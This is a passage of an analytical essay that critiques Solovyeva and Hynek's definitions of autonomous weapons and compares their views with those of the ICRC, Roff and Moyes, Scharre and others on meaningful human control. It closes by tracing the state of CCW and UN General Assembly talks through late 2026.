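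Both sources have a stake in their claims, since a developer gains from seeming advanced and a country at war gains from exposing its enemy. This is the ambiguity that Solovyeva and Hynek described, but physical wreckage from several attacks is better evidence than anything available on Libya. Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI has no such stake and treats the matter as settled. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons a "battlefield reality" and says they cause casualties daily in the Russian-Ukrainian war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes a race towards full autonomy, which suggests that the armies are still some way from it.

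Solovyeva and Hynek's view therefore still fits the weapons in the Brave1 tests, at least until lock-on. It probably no longer holds for autonomous weapons in general. It summarized the public record in 2022, and that record now includes credible reports of attacks in which no person chose the final target.

### Does the line between script and learning hold?

Solovyeva and Hynek agree with McFarland that the distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" systems is artificial. But people who draw that distinction often mean something close to the pair's own second scale, which runs from fixed rules to adaptation. Solovyeva and Hynek base their definition on that scale, so they rely on the distinction they reject. McFarland's argument that a machine's behaviour comes from its developers does not resolve this inconsistency, because it applies to a learning weapon as much as to a scripted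 one.

Solovyeva and Hynek could reply that differences of degree still matter on a spectrum like theirs. Programmers know what their script tells a weapon to do, whereas nobody wrote the rule a neural network uses to recognise a soldier. That difference is real, but it gives less assurance than it seems to, because a script is predictable only in situations its programmers foresaw, as the critics in the 2018 article had argued about rigid software.

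Suppose an army moves an SGR-A1 from the demilitarised zone to the edge of a town, switches it to autonomous mode and leaves. The robot fires at anything warm, moving and human-sized, and it kills people without anyone approving or supervising the attacks. Anyone worried about human control should worry more about this sentry than about the Kalashnikov module, which is at least meant to spare unarmed people. But if the sentry's fixed program makes it scripted, the 2023 scheme counts the module as an AWS and not the sentry.

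Solovyeva and Hynek might answer that moving the SGR-A1 changes its classification, since they called it scripted largely because of its surroundings. But then the second scale measures the place as well as the software, which brings back the 2018 condition about open environments without naming it. The Pentagon's definition handles the case more easily because it depends on neither the software nor the place.

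Modern machine vision is hard to grade for a different reason. Engineers can train a recognition program, freeze it and install it in a drone. Its behaviour is then fixed before launch, as in a script, but it comes from examples rather than written rules. Solovyeva and Hynek discuss a program of this kind, their tank example, under learning. On their first scale, however, a Ukrainian drone that uses such software to follow a target chosen by its pilot resembles the fire-and-forget missile, which they exclude.

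The drone in Zaporizhzhia exposes a weakness in the first scale too. If its software did choose the petrol station, the scale would count this as autonomous non-lethal engagement because the target was an object, even though three people died.

The distinction between scripted and learning weapons identifies a real source of unpredictability, but it works badly as the boundary of what counts as an autonomous weapon. The neuroscientists Badman and Rajan (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, make better use of a similar idea. They single out weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, but treat them as a subset of lethal autonomous weapons. The sentry outside the town then remains an autonomous weapon, and lawmakers can still write additional rules for weapons that learn.

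The choice of definition affects the talks on these weapons. Enemark observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British parliament, that disputes over definitions have often delayed these talks. A government that preferred few restrictions could adopt Solovyeva and Hynek's definition to keep all its scripted weapons, including those that kill people, out of the negotiations.

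## Human control as a rule: Solovyeva and Hynek against the ICRC, Roff and Scharre

Besides defining which weapons a law would cover, lawmakers have to decide what to demand of the people who use them. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known answer, which Solovyeva and Hynek have neither clearly endorsed nor rejected. They made their 2018 argument without using the phrase, and in 2023 they used it only when quoting others: the 2015 open letter by AI researchers, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Campaign.

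Solovyeva and Hynek had an obvious chance to criticise the idea of human control when they discussed two of those quotations, but they objected only to how the weapons were described. Human Rights Watch defines killer robots as weapons that could select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", and they object that this would cover weapons that attack only objects. PAX describes weapons that use "sensors and/or artificial intelligence" and are outside meaningful human control, and they object that this leaves it unclear whether such a weapon needs AI. They also cite *Meaning-less human control*, a 2021 study of air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, but only for the point that older weapons have set precedents worth exploring.

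The abstract of Solovyeva and Hynek's 2021 article, *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers ethics, law and the prospects of a ban, and contains no verdict on human control either. *In Corporate We Trust* (Vincent, 2023), a master's thesis that builds on the article, describes it as a study of who has power over the question. Solovyeva and Hynek took four kinds of power from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Compulsory power is one actor's direct influence on what another does, while institutional power works indirectly, through shared bodies and rules. Structural power comes from an actor's position, and productive power from the knowledge and language that people use. According to Vincent, they held that "everything starts" with productive power, because the framing of the weapons shapes the ethical argument. "Meaningful human control" could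 be treated as an example, since the phrase changed what diplomats argued about, but this is an inference. The book has no chapter on human control, and its published description contains no verdict on it.

### The case against the Campaign

The 2023 article is mainly about why the Campaign failed to get its ban. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the Campaign gathered so many supporters that they no longer agreed on what a killer robot was, whether any existed or whether one needed AI. China cited the lack of a definition, and Russia the lack of working examples, as reasons to hold back. Newspapers illustrated the subject with the Terminator, although campaigners asked them to stop, and this made the case easy to dismiss. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots if that was what the term meant. Solovyeva and Hynek object to the Campaign's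 strategy, not to a ban, and tentatively suggest that expert talks aiming at a "lowest common denominator" may suit such complicated weapons better.

They do not say what that lowest common denominator would be. Scharre's *Army of None* lists some candidates short of a full ban: a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people, "rules of the road" for their use, or a general principle about human judgement in war. These differ greatly in what they would forbid, so a diplomat who prefers modest aims would still have to choose among them.

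Solovyeva and Hynek's explanation of why a ban stalled also depends on the kind of rule that states want. A ban on a type of weapon needs a clear definition of that type. Their example of a successful ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which dealt with a specific weapon and one well-defined harm, permanent blindness. A rule on human control can work with much less precision. They don't consider this alternative in their explanation, though diplomats had been discussing it for years.

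### The ICRC would prohibit more than their category covers

In 2014 the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as those "with autonomy in the 'critical functions' of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". Solovyeva and Hynek quoted this definition without objection in 2018, but by 2023 they found it too broad because it includes weapons that attack only objects. They also thought the ICRC added to the confusion by saying that autonomous weapons do not necessarily contain AI. They wrote that the ICRC had used its legal expertise and the trust it enjoys to support the Campaign.

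The ICRC's May 2021 proposal is narrower than the Campaign's original demand. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. They would restrict the rest. They could limit targets to objects that are military by nature, limit how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates, keep it away from civilians, and require supervision with the means to intervene and switch it off. A Harpy sent against a radar in an empty desert could probably meet most of these conditions, though it might not meet the requirement for effective supervision.

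Solovyeva and Hynek quote Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, saying that states should rule out using autonomous weapons against human beings. They do not compare this with their own definition, which also centres on human targets. The two positions are closer than the criticism suggests, with one large difference. The ICRC would prohibit a weapon if it attacks people or if its effects are unpredictable. Solovyeva and Hynek's category requires a weapon that attacks people to be capable of learning or adaptation as well, so the SGR-A1 sentry in autonomous mode would fall under the ICRC's prohibition but outside their category.

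The complaint about breadth is also weaker against the 2021 proposal than against the 2014 definition. The ICRC can use a broad definition because it does not want to ban everything the definition covers. It needs the breadth to put any limits on the Harpy and similar weapons.

Some of the official definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) are closer to Solovyeva and Hynek's. Norway's 2017 definition excludes highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, much as Solovyeva and Hynek did a year later. NATO calls a system automated if it follows predetermined rules, and autonomous if it acts on acquired knowledge and a changing awareness of the situation, which is close to the pair's distinction between following a script and learning.

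One objection in the 2018 article applies to nearly all of these proposals. An autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one from outside, and its owner could restore the autonomous software within minutes of an inspection. Solovyeva and Hynek only report this objection, but it is a serious difficulty for the ICRC. If there were limits on where and for how long commanders could use a weapon, inspectors could at least examine orders and logs, provided the state kept them and was willing to show them.

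The ICRC has held to its position. In October 2023 Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The ICRC's 2026 legal paper supports the same aim.

### Roff on target lists, and a framework the pair never answer

Heather Roff approached human control differently in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014). Most of the debate then was about whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian, but Roff looked at an earlier stage, when a military turns its war aims into objectives and the objectives into a list of targets. Roff argued that drawing up this list is strategic work, and that a machine that did it would undermine the chain of command and make the people in it redundant.

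Solovyeva and Hynek cite the problem in their fifth dilemma, on strategy, but rely on a summary by another scholar, Srđan Korać. He describes a possible loss of control over "the conduct of military operations, even the entire war", and omits the target list, which was central to Roff's argument. They reply that the weapons would supplement human forces, that strategy would keep its "inevitable human flavour", and that leaders might control their forces better in a crisis because machines do exactly what people program them to do. The last reply addresses the fear that robots will disobey, but Roff's worry was that an obedient robot would have the job of choosing the targets.

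The difference matters more now that American military staffs use software such as Maven to identify targets. Solovyeva and Hynek's 2023 scheme classes software that only recommends targets as a supporting function, far removed from AWS. By Roff's argument, such software could still weaken human control if staff came to accept its lists without much thought. Solovyeva and Hynek do not draw this contrast themselves.

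Two years later, Roff considered what control should consist of with Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, begin with two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense.

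From there they list what control requires:

- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user needs accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the place where they will use it.
- People must exercise their judgement in time for it to matter, and be able to intervene in time.
- Someone must be accountable for what happens.

They then apply these requirements at three stages. Before a war, the requirements apply to design, testing and training. During it, they apply to the commanders and operators who plan and carry out attacks, and afterwards to the people who investigate and assign responsibility. Roff and Moyes also insist that a human must make a new legal judgement before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. Otherwise a commander could call a month of strikes across a province a single attack and approve it once.

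Solovyeva and Hynek do not respond to this framework in either article, though they share its concern with predictability. McFarland's argument about developers does little to satisfy the framework's other requirements, which concern the people who use the weapon or are accountable for it.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives a fuller reply in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He includes Roff and Moyes among the writers whose demands he considers a ban in disguise. Wood argues that a user can control an unsupervised weapon by limiting its targets and operation beforehand. His example is a smart thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warm room, the colleague may fall ill. Wood holds that the owner has then failed in a duty but was in control of the thermostat all along.

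Wood's argument improves on McFarland's because it gives control to the person who deploys the weapon. It works best where that person could have known the relevant facts. The owner of the thermostat knew about the visitor, but a commander who launches a weapon that will operate for six hours may be unable to know who will drive into the area in the fifth hour. Schmitt's point about control at activation has the same weakness.

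Some opponents would want human control even if the forecasts were perfect. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Solovyeva and Hynek report such arguments under their second dilemma, on removing human judgement from killing. But when they discuss control directly, they tie it to prediction, and better prediction would not satisfy these critics.

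### Scharre and the missing scale

Paul Scharre's test is easier to pass. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre proposed three elements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that they are acting lawfully. And the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must allow effective control over its use. The test does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch, so an unsupervised missile can pass if the person who fired it knew enough.

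In their 2018 work, Solovyeva and Hynek often quote Scharre on both sides of the debate. They take from him both the fear that machines will outpace human decisions and the hope that machines will follow orders more exactly than people. They do not discuss his three elements, so any disagreement about them can only be inferred.

In describing autonomy, Scharre separates the task a machine performs, the human's relationship to the machine during that task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. A weapon can rank high on any one of these and low on the others. Solovyeva and Hynek use two scales, share of the kill chain and complexity of behaviour, which roughly match Scharre's task and sophistication. They have no separate scale for the human's role.

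Solovyeva and Hynek seem to have deliberately left out the loop as a way of grading autonomy. They note that people call drones "human-in-the-loop" and defence batteries "human-on-the-loop", but write that the autonomy of these weapons is "no different, in principle" from a landmine's, because all of them carry out a script. They thus explicitly reject grading autonomy by the loop, though they do not direct this at Scharre.

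Solovyeva and Hynek's first scale captures part of the human's role, since a weapon that performs only supporting functions leaves the decision to fire to a person. But their table does not distinguish a weapon that someone supervises from one that nobody does. Two Kalashnikov modules in autonomous mode would share a cell even if an officer was watching one through a camera and could switch it off, while a retreating unit had left the other on a hill with no radio link. A rule on human control would have to treat the two very differently.

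Other definitions include the human's role. Scharre and Horowitz, whom Vincent quotes, define an autonomous weapon by whether "a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". The Dutch government's definition, in Taddeo and Blanchard's collection, mentions both the human decision to deploy the weapon and the understanding that nobody can stop the attack afterwards. With either definition, a lawyer would know where to look for the responsible person.

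Solovyeva and Hynek's scheme is a poor basis for a rule about human control because it measures only the weapon. Leaving out the human's role has some merit, since a scale that gave a weapon credit for a supervisor with little real control would overstate how much control people have over it.

### What the talks had agreed by late 2026

The firmest agreement in the CCW is still the 2019 principle on human responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the international consensus stops there. Solovyeva and Hynek's 2018 article helps explain why so many states could accept the principle. The defenders of autonomous weapons it cites already held that responsibility lies "unconditionally" with the people who program and deploy them. The principle satisfies these defenders but does not address the critics' fear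 that soldiers would take the blame for machines they "barely control at best".

Since 2023 a CCW group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Its 2025 text calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the older phrase fell out of use because some states found it too political, though he sees the new one as continuing the same idea. The new wording looks like a compromise between "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in Pentagon policy, and "control", the campaigners' word. "Context-appropriate" lets each government decide how much judgment or control a situation requires.

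States have also taken the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. Bode and colleagues (2023) had concluded that effective rules would probably depend on a process outside the CCW. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force by late 2026.

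Solovyeva and Hynek predicted that the strong stigma which worked against landmines "will not work with AWS", and so far they have been right. If "meaningful human control" did become too political to keep, that gives them some further support. Their preferred alternative, expert talks in search of a lowest common denominator, has been less successful. Government experts have been doing something close to this in the CCW since 2017, working by consensus and often on definitions and technical characteristics. They have produced principles and a draft, but no binding rule. Their slow progress counts against the pair's remedy as well as the Campaign's, and it suggests that some powerful states may not want to be bound.
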